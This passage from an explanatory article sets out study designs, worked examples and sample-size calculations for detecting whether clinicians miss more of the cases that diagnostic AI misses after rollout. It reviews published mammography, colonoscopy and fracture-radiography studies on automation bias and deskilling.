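| Comparison with sites without the AI | The change at a site with the AI and the change at sites that do not have it yet | All sites would have changed by the same amount | Experienced radiologists leave one of the sites |
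| Staggered rollout in random order | Sites with and without the AI in the same month | Only chance sets the order, and sites do not influence each other | A site with rapidly rising volume gets the AI ahead of its turn |
| Random withholding | Cases with and without the AI in the same period | Physicians read cases without the AI as they would have if the hospital had never introduced it | Months of work with the AI change how physicians read without it |

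With any of these designs, the hospital should track both the share of diseased patients whom physicians miss and the share of healthy patients in whom they report disease. It also has to find errors in the same way throughout.

### One department, two periods

*Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Savage, Tanwar and colleagues, 2024) compared two periods at a single center. The AI checked head CT scans for bleeding and showed positive results in a pop-up window. From May 12 to June 30, 2021, radiologists read 3,716 scans without the AI. From September 30 to December 4, they read 6,238 scans with it.

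The radiologists' sensitivity was 98.6% without the AI and 98.9% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their specificity fell from 99.8% to 99.3%, which was statistically significant. In the second phase, with the AI, they wrongly reported bleeding on roughly 34 of the 4,870 scans without any, when it would have been about 10 at the earlier rate. Reports on scans with bleeding took about two and a half hours in both phases.

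One would expect extra false alarms if radiologists sometimes accepted wrong flags, but the design cannot establish that they did. The share of scans with bleeding rose from 19.8% to 21.9%, so the patients differed slightly between phases. AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?* reports 24 radiologists in the first phase and 25 in the second, so at least one was new. American hospitals also take on new trainees in July, which fell between the two phases.

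The stable sensitivity is only mildly reassuring. It is based on about 10 missed bleeds in the first phase and 15 in the second. The reviewers checked every scan on which the report and the AI disagreed but only some of the others, so they may have overlooked bleeds that both missed.

The study avoided a common mistake by having the AI analyze the scans in both phases, so the reviewers could use its disagreements with the reports to look for errors in both. A hospital that starts using the AI and reviewing disagreements on the same day will find misses that would previously have gone unnoticed, so its recorded error rate will rise even if its radiologists have improved.

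### Interrupted time series

A department's error rate may already be rising or falling before rollout. An interrupted time series takes this into account by estimating the earlier trend from monthly data and measuring how far the later months depart from it. The usual method is segmented regression:

miss rate in month *t* = β₀ + β₁ × *t* + β₂ × after + β₃ × months since rollout + error

The variable *t* numbers the months from the start of the data. "After" is 0 before rollout and 1 from the first month with the AI. "Months since rollout" is 0 up to and including that first month, then rises by 1 each month. The error term is the random variation that the other terms don't explain.

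- β₀ is the starting level, the miss rate that the earlier trend implies for month 0.
- β₁ is the monthly change before rollout.
- β₂ is the sudden jump or drop in the first month with the AI, compared with where the earlier trend would have put that month.
- β₃ is the change in the slope. After rollout, the miss rate changes by β₁ + β₃ each month.

If physicians start relying on the AI only as they come to trust it, the harm will appear mainly in β₃.

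Suppose a department begins a training program a year before rollout, and its radiologists miss fewer clots every month. When the AI arrives, the improvement nearly stops:

| Miss rate | First month | Last month | 12-month average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before rollout | 20.0% | 14.5% | 17.25% |
| After rollout | 15.0% | 13.9% | 14.45% |
| After rollout, if the earlier trend had continued | 14.0% | 8.5% | 11.25% |

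A simple before-and-after comparison shows the miss rate falling by 2.8 percentage points, so the hospital would credit the AI with an improvement. In the regression, the miss rate started at 20.5% (β₀) and fell by 0.5 points a month before rollout (β₁ = −0.5). It jumped by 1 point at rollout (β₂), and the monthly decline then slowed to 0.1 points (β₃ = +0.4). On average, the miss rate after rollout was 3.2 points higher than if the earlier trend had continued. If the department sees 1,000 patients with clots a year, that amounts to 32 more missed cases than expected.

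This conclusion depends on assuming that the trend would have continued for another year. The miss rate could not keep falling by half a point a month indefinitely, because it would reach zero in month 41. If training was already yielding smaller improvements, the straight line exaggerates the harm. The department should check whether the decline had begun to flatten before rollout and whether a curve fits those months better than a line.

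The regression also cannot separate the AI's effect from that of anything else that changed in the same month. If a sharper scanner arrives with the AI, β₂ measures their combined effect. A hospital can avoid this by leaving a few months between the two changes and adding a second set of terms for the scanner. It can also exclude the first weeks after rollout, when physicians are still learning the software. Neighboring months tend to have similar error rates, and some diseases are seasonal. If the analysis doesn't account for both, the results will look more certain than they are.

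Follow-up records can create a false trend. A missed disease has had two years to be discovered in a patient scanned two years ago, but only a few weeks in a patient scanned last month. The most recent months will therefore appear to have the fewest misses. To prevent this, the hospital can follow every patient for the same length of time, such as 90 days, and leave out patients whose 90 days are not yet over.

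### Sites that do not have the AI yet

A second hospital without the AI can show what would have happened without the rollout, so nobody has to extrapolate from the earlier trend. Suppose this hospital ran the same training program, and its miss rate fell from 17.25% to 11.25% over the same two years. Its rate fell by 6.0 points, while the rate at the hospital with the AI fell by 2.8, so the AI is again estimated to have added 3.2 points to the miss rate. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

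Before rollout, the two hospitals' error rates must have been rising or falling at the same speed, though one rate can be higher than the other. The analyst should plot both for at least a year before rollout. Even if the lines are parallel, they can diverge later for reasons unrelated to the AI, for example if several experienced radiologists leave one hospital. Hospitals also choose when to buy an AI, and a department that buys one because it is short of staff may already be heading for more errors.

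Some of the best-known before-and-after comparisons concern computer-aided detection, an earlier generation of software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) covered 43 facilities in three US states between 1998 and 2002. At the seven that introduced the software, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, which could have been chance, and the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed (4.15 before and 4.20 after).

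Lehman and colleagues followed in 2015 with *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. They analyzed 625,625 mammograms made between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists had read about four fifths of them with the software. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way.

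Among radiologists who worked both with and without the software, the odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high with it (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). That would fit automation bias, although the interval is wide. Some radiologists may also have used the software at one facility and read without it at another, where the patients were different.

Neither result is much evidence of how accurate current AI is, since it is far better than that software. But American radiologists had used computer-aided detection for well over a decade by the time the second study appeared, and most had no baseline of their own that could have shown them the problem sooner.

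### Staggered rollout in random order

A hospital network that plans to install the AI everywhere can draw lots for the order. With eight sites, for example, two might start every three months. Each month, analysts compare the sites that have the AI with those still waiting for it. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge design. A simple version of the analysis is:

error rate = site + month + *a* × AI in use

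The coefficient *a* is the effect of the AI. The site term accounts for lasting differences between sites, and the month term accounts for changes that affect all sites, such as a winter rise in volume. The month term is essential because most readings with AI come late in the study and most without it come early. If over-reliance builds up slowly, a single value of *a* will understate the eventual effect, so analysts should also estimate the effect by time since rollout.

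The sites in the pulmonary embolism study also started at different times, but not in random order, and the COVID-19 pandemic began after the first three had started and before the other five did. A random order prevents managers from giving the AI to the busiest or most enthusiastic departments first, although with only eight sites, the best ones can still come first by chance.

Sites also have to receive the AI in their randomly assigned order. If a site struggling with rising volume receives it early, the comparison is no longer random. Radiologists who work at several sites are another problem, because they may bring habits from a site with the AI to one still waiting for it.

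### Withholding the AI at random

The strongest design randomizes whether physicians see the AI's output for each patient, case or day. Other changes, such as a new scanner, a shift in referrals or a colleague's departure, then affect cases with and without the AI's output about equally.

The physicians should not make this choice themselves, as they did in the German screening study. The AI tagged 59.4% of the examinations in the AI group as normal, compared with 53.3% in the control group, so the control group had a larger share of suspicious examinations. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to examinations that could equally well have ended up in either group. The uncorrected detection rates were 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without. After the correction they were 6.7 and 5.7, which more than doubled the estimated benefit. The correction was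 reasonable, but a result that depends so heavily on it is less secure than one from a randomized trial.

MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial, was randomized. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, 53,043 women received AI-supported screening and 52,872 received standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the software marked suspicious findings and assigned a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram.

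Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, then counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but that were found before the next round or within two years. The results below are from Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. Its headline is wrong about interval cancers, since the AI group had fewer.

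| Measure | Standard reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Invasive interval cancers (number of women) | 89 | 75 |
| Interval cancers of stage T2 or above, mostly larger than 2 cm (number of women) | 48 | 38 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

These rates correspond to about 93 interval cancers with standard reading and 82 with AI. The 12% reduction was not statistically significant, and a rough calculation from the counts puts the true change between a 35% decrease and an 18% increase. The trial was designed to show that AI support did not make interval cancers appreciably more common, and it succeeded.

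Most of the gain in sensitivity came from cancers detected at screening. The AI group had about 75 more of those but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused symptoms.

Some interval cancers are fast-growing tumors that nobody could have seen on the mammogram, so not every interval cancer is a miss. Still, the trial is good evidence that AI support does not have to increase misses overall, even when many mammograms have only one reader instead of two.

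### When the control group changes too

ACCEPT is a colonoscopy trial with centers in Poland. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks possible growths on the screen. The system automatically turns the AI on for some days and off for others.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used data from four of these centers to find out whether working with the AI changes how endoscopists perform without it. They compared about three months before rollout with about three months after it, leaving out each center's first 100 colonoscopies after rollout. The 19 endoscopists averaged nearly 28 years' experience. The main outcome was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist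 finds at least one adenoma or cancer.

| Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 28.4% (226 of 795) |
| After it arrived, AI off | 22.4% (145 of 648) |
| After it arrived, AI on | 25.3% (186 of 734) |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower than before rollout.

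These figures show a weakness of random withholding. An analyst looking only at the period after rollout would see detection rates of 25.3% with the AI and 22.4% without it, and conclude that the AI helps. But detection was lower even with the AI on than it had been before rollout, although this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomized trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI because endoscopists in their control groups had grown used to it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the control endoscopists in each trial had used AI. A hospital that withholds AI output at random should therefore also keep error rates from before rollout.

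The 6-point fall was in unaided performance. It also doesn't measure over-reliance, because the AI was off in those colonoscopies and there was no output to follow. Physicians can keep all their skill and still defer to a wrong output. They can also lose some skill without any immediate harm, as long as the AI is on and finds what they no longer notice. The loss would matter during an outage or whenever the AI misses something that only the physician can find.

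Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study. They distinguish automation bias, an immediate failure of judgment, from "skill reallocation", in which clinicians gradually practice a task less because a tool does it reliably. They don't consider skill reallocation harmful in itself, provided that clinicians can still work safely when the tool fails. They recommend that hospitals audit performance separately with and without the AI, and schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI off.

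### How convincing is the Polish result?

The most serious criticism is that the workload also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the study. The centers used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the analysis rose from 795 before the AI to 1,382 afterward. With 74% more procedures to do, endoscopists may have examined each patient more hastily, but the study has no data on inspection times. Zhou lists this gap as a limitation, as do Budzyń and colleagues. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

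The patients also changed. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the later group included more men and more sedated patients, which should have raised detection. But the later patients were also younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, which should have lowered it. The analysis adjusted for age only by separating patients under 60 from older ones, so it could not remove age differences within each group. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of the patients. Zhou thinks some confounding probably remained and notes that the paper does not make clear whether all the later patients without AI had been randomly assigned. Sánchez adds seasonal variation and longer-term trends as possible explanations.

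The pattern across centers is also ambiguous. Detection fell at all four, which supports a common cause. But it fell most at the two that had started highest, by 12.1 points from 39.7% at one and by 8.4 points from 29.4% at the other. If a center's first figure is high partly by luck, its next one will tend to be lower even if nothing changes. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, known as regression to the mean, and also suggest that the other centers had less room to decline.

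The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). The lost detections therefore seem to have been mainly of less dangerous growths, though advanced adenomas were too rare for the study to rule out a moderate drop in their detection.

The researchers defend their result by arguing that the short study period left little time for other changes, and that the skills of such experienced endoscopists would not normally shift within a few months. The first argument is weak because the screening program stopped during those months. The second may even be a reason not to call the drop "deskilling". When endoscopists with decades of practice suddenly perform worse, reduced attention seems a more likely cause than lost ability, and the researchers themselves suggest that the endoscopists became less motivated and less focused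 without the AI.

Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the decline "points to a genuine change in behavior". The reply they and Mori published to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents is more cautious and summarizes the evidence better. In it, they described the study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for trials to determine whether the effect is genuine.

A larger Norwegian study has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters. Mori took part in both studies.

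| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the increase among inexperienced endoscopists while they used the AI was statistically significant. After adjustment for patient characteristics, neither group performed significantly differently after using the AI than before.

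The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish endoscopists were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues infer that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone. This is plausible, but the Norwegian study could also have missed a real loss. For the inexperienced group, an average of 17 months passed between the first and third phases, long enough for growing experience to hide a loss. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes odds of detection up to 24% lower than before.

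Hospitals that alternate between working with and without AI, or whose physicians also work at a site without it, are closer to the Polish situation. They should therefore track how well physicians perform without AI, starting before rollout and continuing after it, even though the evidence for lasting deskilling is weak.

### Fewer errors overall, more errors on the AI's misses

Even with randomization, all five designs estimate only the effect on the overall error rate. That rate can fall while physicians miss more of the cases that the AI also misses, as in the earlier example of 1,000 scans.

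In the German screening study, a higher overall detection rate may hide automation bias. AI support was associated with 17.6% more detected cancers after adjustment, but among examinations tagged normal, the detection rate was lower with the AI viewer than without it. That difference may be due to chance. However, if radiologists had become less careful with the tagged examinations, the overall detection rate would look just as good.

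In the MASAI trial, the AI group had about 11 fewer interval cancers, a reported reduction of 12%. Radiologists could have missed 11 fewer of the cancers that the AI marked and the same number as before of those it did not mark. The trial would have reported the same reduction if they had missed 40 fewer marked cancers and 29 more unmarked ones.

Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told Allegretto that running the same AI on the control group's mammograms makes it possible to compare radiologists' performance on examinations with low and high risk scores. She wants to test whether the AI has two benefits, reducing false alarms in low-risk examinations and missed cancers in high-risk ones. To detect automation bias, the researchers also need to compare missed cancers in low-risk examinations, where a reassuring score could lead a radiologist to overlook a tumor.

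## Testing whether physicians now miss what the AI misses

To make that comparison, a hospital groups the patients who turned out to have the disease by whether the AI flagged it and whether the physician reported it. Suppose a department has 400 such patients in the year before rollout and 400 in the year after, and the AI misses the disease in 60 of them each year. The department knows which patients the AI missed in the first year because it ran the AI silently, without showing physicians the results.

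| | AI flagged the disease | AI missed it | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before rollout: physician found it | 306 | 42 | 348 |
| Before rollout: physician missed it | 34 | 18 | 52 |
| After rollout: physician found it | 330 | 33 | 363 |
| After rollout: physician missed it | 10 | 27 | 37 |

Physicians missed 13% of all patients before rollout and 9.25% afterward, so the AI appears to have helped. They missed 24 fewer of the patients it flagged but nine more of the 60 it did not flag, where their miss rate rose from 30% to 45%. With so few patients, chance could explain the rise, but automation bias would produce this pattern.

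Three measures summarize the table:

physician miss rate given an AI miss = shared misses ÷ all AI misses

shared-miss rate = shared misses ÷ all patients with the disease

excess joint error = shared-miss rate − (AI miss rate × physician miss rate)

The product in the last formula is the shared-miss rate we would expect if the physicians and the AI made errors independently. An excess above zero means they tend to miss the same patients. The term comes from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which uses it to track how much people's errors depend on a model's.

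| Measure | Before rollout | After rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Physician miss rate given an AI miss | 30% | 45% |
| Shared-miss rate | 4.5% | 6.75% |
| Shared-miss rate expected from independent errors | 1.95% | 1.39% |
| Excess joint error | 2.55 points | 5.36 points |

Excess joint error more than doubled, but part of that increase is good news. The measure can also be written as:

excess joint error = AI miss rate × AI detection rate × (physician miss rate given an AI miss − physician miss rate given an AI flag)

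Excess joint error therefore rises whenever the gap between physicians' miss rates in the two groups widens, even if the only change is that physicians get better at the cases the AI flags. If physicians had still missed 18 of the 60 cases the AI missed after rollout, but only 10 of the 340 it flagged, excess joint error would have risen to 3.45 points even though neither group of patients was worse off. The physician miss rate given an AI miss doesn't depend on how physicians do on flagged cases, so it should be the main measure.

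### AI misses are often hard cases

A department that first builds this table after rollout will find that its physicians miss 45% of the patients the AI missed and only 3% of those it flagged. Automation bias doesn't explain all of this difference. The physicians in the example already missed 30% of the first group and 10% of the second when none of them had seen the AI's output. Small or faint lesions are hard for both physicians and the AI to detect.

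RSNA's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?* describes a Korean study in which AI missed 14% of 1,097 invasive cancers. Radiologists had also missed about a third of those cancers. The researchers ran the software on old mammograms, so reliance on it is unlikely to explain the shared misses. Radiologists judged 62% of the AI's misses to be actionable.

A Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, gives similar evidence. The AI gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, which they had not found. Some interval cancers would have been invisible to anyone at screening, which makes the overlap between what the AI and radiologists miss look larger than it is. Amoei and colleagues cite *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang,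 Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) as further evidence that the lesions radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI.

Software engineers met the same problem in the 1980s. Amoei and colleagues describe an experiment in which 27 independently developed versions of a program each went through a million tests. The versions failed on the same tests much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. A theoretical analysis published a year earlier had explained how such failures arise when some inputs are hard for any program.

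Physicians and AI still miss only some of the same cases. According to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025) found in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* that AI tends to overlook very small lesions without calcifications, while radiologists more often miss larger, calcified tumors. For language models, Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which the models' errors resembled one another more than they resembled physicians' errors.

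A high shared-miss rate after rollout therefore does not prove automation bias by itself. In the example, the department can suspect automation bias only because it knows the rate was 30% before rollout. If physicians had missed 27 of the 60 before rollout too, the AI would have done no harm on these patients.

### Why the version has to stay the same

The comparison works only if the same locked version of the AI sorts the patients in both periods. A different version would miss different patients, so the physicians' miss rate among those patients could change even if the physicians themselves had not.

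The Norwegian study shows how large this effect could be. An older version of the software gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 93.5% for the newer one. For interval cancers, the two versions were about equal, at 45.0% and 44.5%. Suppose a screening program has 300 cancers found at screening and 100 interval cancers, and counts any score below the highest as an AI miss:

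| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| AI misses among the 300 cancers that radiologists found | 39 | 20 |
| AI misses among the 100 interval cancers | 55 | 56 |
| Share of AI misses that radiologists also missed | 59% | 74% |

The radiologists' readings are identical in both columns. If a program used the older version for its baseline and the newer one after rollout, the rate would rise by 15 points, which might prompt an unnecessary investigation.

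The update also made the AI better only at finding cancers that radiologists had found anyway. Amoei and colleagues warn that a model can improve on average while becoming a worse complement to clinicians, which they call complementarity drift. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect something similar. In its model, the human and the AI draw on a common pool of evidence. As long as the AI's sources stay the same, the human already has roughly the same share of the AI's information, however capable the AI becomes. Two versions of one product are weak evidence for the theory, but a hospital should not assume that a more accurate update will catch more of its physicians' misses.

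Even if the AI software doesn't change, the cases it misses may be harder in one year than in another. The AI's scores for these cases give a partial check, because the same software produced them in both periods. Suppose that before rollout, 30 of the 60 cases the AI missed scored just below the threshold and physicians missed 3 of them, while the other 30 scored far below it and physicians missed 15. If the mix shifted to 20 just below the threshold and 40 far below it, physicians who read exactly as before would miss 22 instead of 18. Only the remaining five of the 27 physician misses after rollout would need another explanation. The hospital should make the same check with lesion size, image quality and the share of emergency patients.

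Reviewers also have to search for misses in the same way before and after rollout. If they wait until rollout to start sampling cases that both the physician and the AI called negative, the rate at which physicians miss what the AI misses will appear to rise from zero.

### Choosing a control group

The rise from 30% to 45% could still have a cause other than the AI, such as the loss of two experienced radiologists. The 340 patients whose disease the AI flagged look like a convenient control group, since the same radiologists read their scans in the same months. The radiologists' miss rate fell by 7 points for these patients and rose by 15 points for patients whose disease the AI did not flag. Using the flagged patients as the control would put the harm at 22 points.

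That calculation is wrong because the AI also changed how physicians read the flagged scans. Its flags are probably the main reason they now miss 3% of those patients instead of 10%, so subtracting this change counts a benefit of the AI as additional harm. If physicians had continued to miss 18 of the 60, the same calculation would still show a deterioration of 7 points.

A site that does not have the AI yet is a better control. The hospital runs the locked version silently on that site's cases from both years and again looks only at the patients the AI missed. Suppose physicians there missed 18 of 60 in the first year and 21 of 60 in the second. Their miss rate rose by 5 points without any AI, so the estimated effect at the first hospital falls from 15 points to 10, or from nine patients to six. This comparison requires that miss rates at the two sites were following similar trends beforehand.

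The MASAI team plans to run its AI on the control group's mammograms, which would be an even stronger test because women were randomly assigned to screening with or without AI support. No results of this comparison appear to be public yet. In an October 2026 review, Sánchez counts three protocol-defined analyses of the trial so far. Lång told Allegretto that her team is also reviewing the interval cancers to determine which were visible in retrospect.

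According to the Norwegian study, MASAI used version 1.7 of the Transpara software, and only one radiologist read examinations with scores from 1 to 9. In the control group, two radiologists would have read the same examinations. If the pending results show more missed cancers among low-scoring examinations in the AI group, the cause could be the lack of a second reader rather than automation bias. The researchers could reduce this problem by comparing the single reader in the AI group with the first of the two readers in the control group.

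The number of cases will also be small. If the older version's results in Norway apply in Sweden, about 55% of the interval cancers had a score below 10, or roughly 51 in the control group and 45 in the AI group.

### A fracture study with the AI run on earlier cases

One hospital study comes close to the recommended design. Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues (2026), in *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, compared X-rays from 16 days in November 2023, when radiologists at Semmelweis University in Budapest had no AI, with X-rays from 13 days in February 2024, when they could consult it if they wished. The researchers later ran the AI on the November X-rays. They report how many fractures each side found alone, and together with the published sensitivities, this is enough to reconstruct the joint table:

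| | November, without AI | February, AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Fractures | 621 | 567 |
| Fractures the AI missed | 76 | 37 |
| Of those, fractures the radiologists also missed | 5 (6.6%) | 0 |
| Fractures the AI found | 545 | 530 |
| Of those, fractures the radiologists missed | 63 (11.6%) | 57 (10.8%) |

Radiologists reported every fracture that the AI missed in February, so there is no sign of automation bias here. There is also little sign that the AI helped, since radiologists missed almost the same share of the fractures it found whether or not they could see its output. The hospital did not record who used the AI, so perhaps many radiologists never opened it and were therefore unaffected by it.

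The November column is more surprising because radiologists missed a smaller share of the fractures the AI missed than of those it detected, making excess joint error slightly negative, at about −0.5 points. This would mean the AI's misses were, if anything, easier for people to see than other fractures.

Some of the fractures the AI missed may have been obvious to any radiologist, because the software sometimes draws one box around two neighboring fractures and the researchers counted each fracture separately. The reference standard probably also kept some shared misses out of the table. A single musculoskeletal radiologist decided which fractures were real, working from the X-rays without clinical information, and an expert then reviewed the cases in which the AI and the report disagreed. If this radiologist overlooked the same subtle fracture as the AI and the original reader, the table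 would not include it. CT scans or follow-up X-rays might have shown more shared misses in both periods.

The AI's sensitivity also showed a statistically significant rise between the two periods, from 87.8% to 93.5%. Either the software or its settings had changed, or the February fractures were easier for it to detect. In either case, the 37 fractures the AI missed in February may differ from the 76 it missed in November. A hospital that repeats this study should lock the software version, log who opens the AI's output and use a reference standard that does not depend on the same X-rays.

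### An audit before adopting a language model

Amoei and colleagues propose a similar table for language models, which a hospital would fill in before adopting one. Clinicians first record their diagnosis and plan without help. The hospital then runs the locked model on the same information and scores both against a reference standard set in advance. This audit includes every case and counts any kind of diagnostic error, unlike the table of patients with one disease.

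In their worked example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8.0%, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. Clinicians therefore make errors in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases. The observed rate is 2.1 times as high, an excess joint error of about 0.8 percentage points. Clinicians are wrong in 20% of the cases the model gets wrong and in 9% of the others.

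The paper suggests an example limit: reject a model if shared errors are more than 1.2 times as common as they would be if physicians and the model erred independently. It recommends a separate, stricter limit for cases where an error could cause serious harm. If the confidence interval includes the limit, the hospital has to review more cases or restrict where it uses the model.

The audit is useful, but a limit of 1.2 is too strict. By the paper's calculation, a clinician and a model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Real pairs will do worse because some cases are hard for both. In the example of 400 patients, before any physician had seen the AI's output, shared misses were already 2.3 times as common as they would be if errors were independent. A hospital that applied the limit would have rejected an AI that went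 on to reduce missed diagnoses from 52 to 37.

The audit makes more sense as a baseline. Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to repeat it with clinicians using the model, then recalculate the table from samples of routine cases. They treat a rise in the rate of shared errors and a fall in the number of clinician errors the model catches as warning signs. The second sign is ambiguous, because the model will also catch fewer errors if clinicians make fewer.

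Nobody appears to have published such a table for unaided clinicians and a locked language model on a hospital's own cases. Hospitals that already use these models have probably lost the easiest opportunity to create one, because their clinicians' unaided judgments may now reflect months of work with the AI.

### Physicians do not always defer

The best evidence that people start to share an AI's errors comes from experiments. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, when breast-screening readers could see the AI's output, they found far fewer of the cancers it had missed. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern outside medicine. They collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether a statement was true or an AI agent's plan was safe. Three people answered each question, and the researchers used the most common answer.

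| | Without help | With three suggested answers | With the task split into parts, mostly pre-filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where the model was wrong | 36–37% | 20.6% | 21.8% |

The two kinds of help came from different models, which is why the unaided accuracy in the last row varies slightly. Overall accuracy barely changed, but people became much worse at the questions the model got wrong. The researchers kept each model's answers fixed for the comparison, as in a hospital that locks its AI. But they did not design the comparison to establish cause and effect, and their participants were online workers with no special training.

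The breast-screening study by Sossavi and colleagues is evidence that physicians do not always react this way. Four radiologists acted as second readers of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. For each woman, they saw the marks of a first reader, which was either an AI or one of five other radiologists, chosen at random. They could accept the marks, dismiss them or add their own. In a random half of cases, they also learned whether the first reader was the AI.

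Second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong opinion when it came from the AI. After adjustment for whether the first reader was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was the AI as when it was a radiologist. The paper also reports that second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they learned who the first reader was, up from 13.6%, although its own table of outcomes implies about 12% overall.

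The radiologists' skepticism may not fully explain the difference, because the AI's mistakes could have been easier to recognize than a colleague's. Some of its marks were on normal tissue or on coarse, harmless calcifications. Second readers removed 63% of its marks on such calcifications but only 21% of those on benign masses. The skepticism also led second readers to dismiss 13 cancers that the AI had marked correctly, while they dismissed none that a radiologist had marked.

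Most of the corrections concerned false alarms, so the main result provides little evidence about errors of omission. The first readers missed a cancer in 52 readings, and the second readers found it in 20 of them. The published table does not separate the AI's misses from the radiologists', but the sensitivities for each arm suggest that roughly 14 of the 32 shared misses occurred when the AI had read first and 18 when a radiologist had. Both kinds of first reader missed similar shares of the cancers, so the second readers don't seem to have trusted an unmarked image more when the AI had read it first.

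They may still have trusted it too much. None of them read the mammograms without a first reader's marks, so the study cannot show how many of the 32 cancers they would have found alone. About a fifth of the breasts they examined contained cancer, compared with well under 1% in routine screening, which would make most radiologists more watchful than usual.

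## Sample size, repeated testing and comparisons between physicians

An experimenter can fill a test with cancers, but a hospital has to wait for the AI to miss something. In the example of 400 patients a year, that happened 60 times in each period, and the physicians' miss rate on those cases rose from 30% to 45%. The 95% confidence interval for the rise is:

difference ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) ÷ *n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ÷ *n*₂)

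Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of AI misses, both 60. The square root is 0.087, so the interval is 15 ± 17 points, or about −2 to +32. This is consistent with anything from a slight improvement to a doubling of the physicians' miss rate.

To plan a comparison, the hospital chooses the smallest rise it wants to detect and the power, which is the chance of detecting that rise if it is real. For a power of 80% and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of AI misses needed in each period is:

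*n* = (1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)))² ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

*p̄* is the average of the two rates, here 0.375. The terms in the bracket are 1.34 and 0.57. The square of their sum is 3.65, and dividing by 0.15² gives 163 cases per period. With only 60 cases per period, the power is about 40%, so the hospital would miss a rise of this size more often than it would detect one.

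If the AI misses 15% of disease, 163 AI misses require about 1,087 patients with the disease. The number of scans depends on prevalence:

| Rise in physicians' miss rate | AI misses needed per period | Scans at 10% prevalence | Scans at 0.6% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 60% | 42 | 2,800 | 46,700 |
| 30% to 45% | 163 | 10,900 | 181,000 |
| 30% to 40% | 356 | 23,700 | 396,000 |
| 30% to 35% | 1,377 | 91,800 | 1,530,000 |

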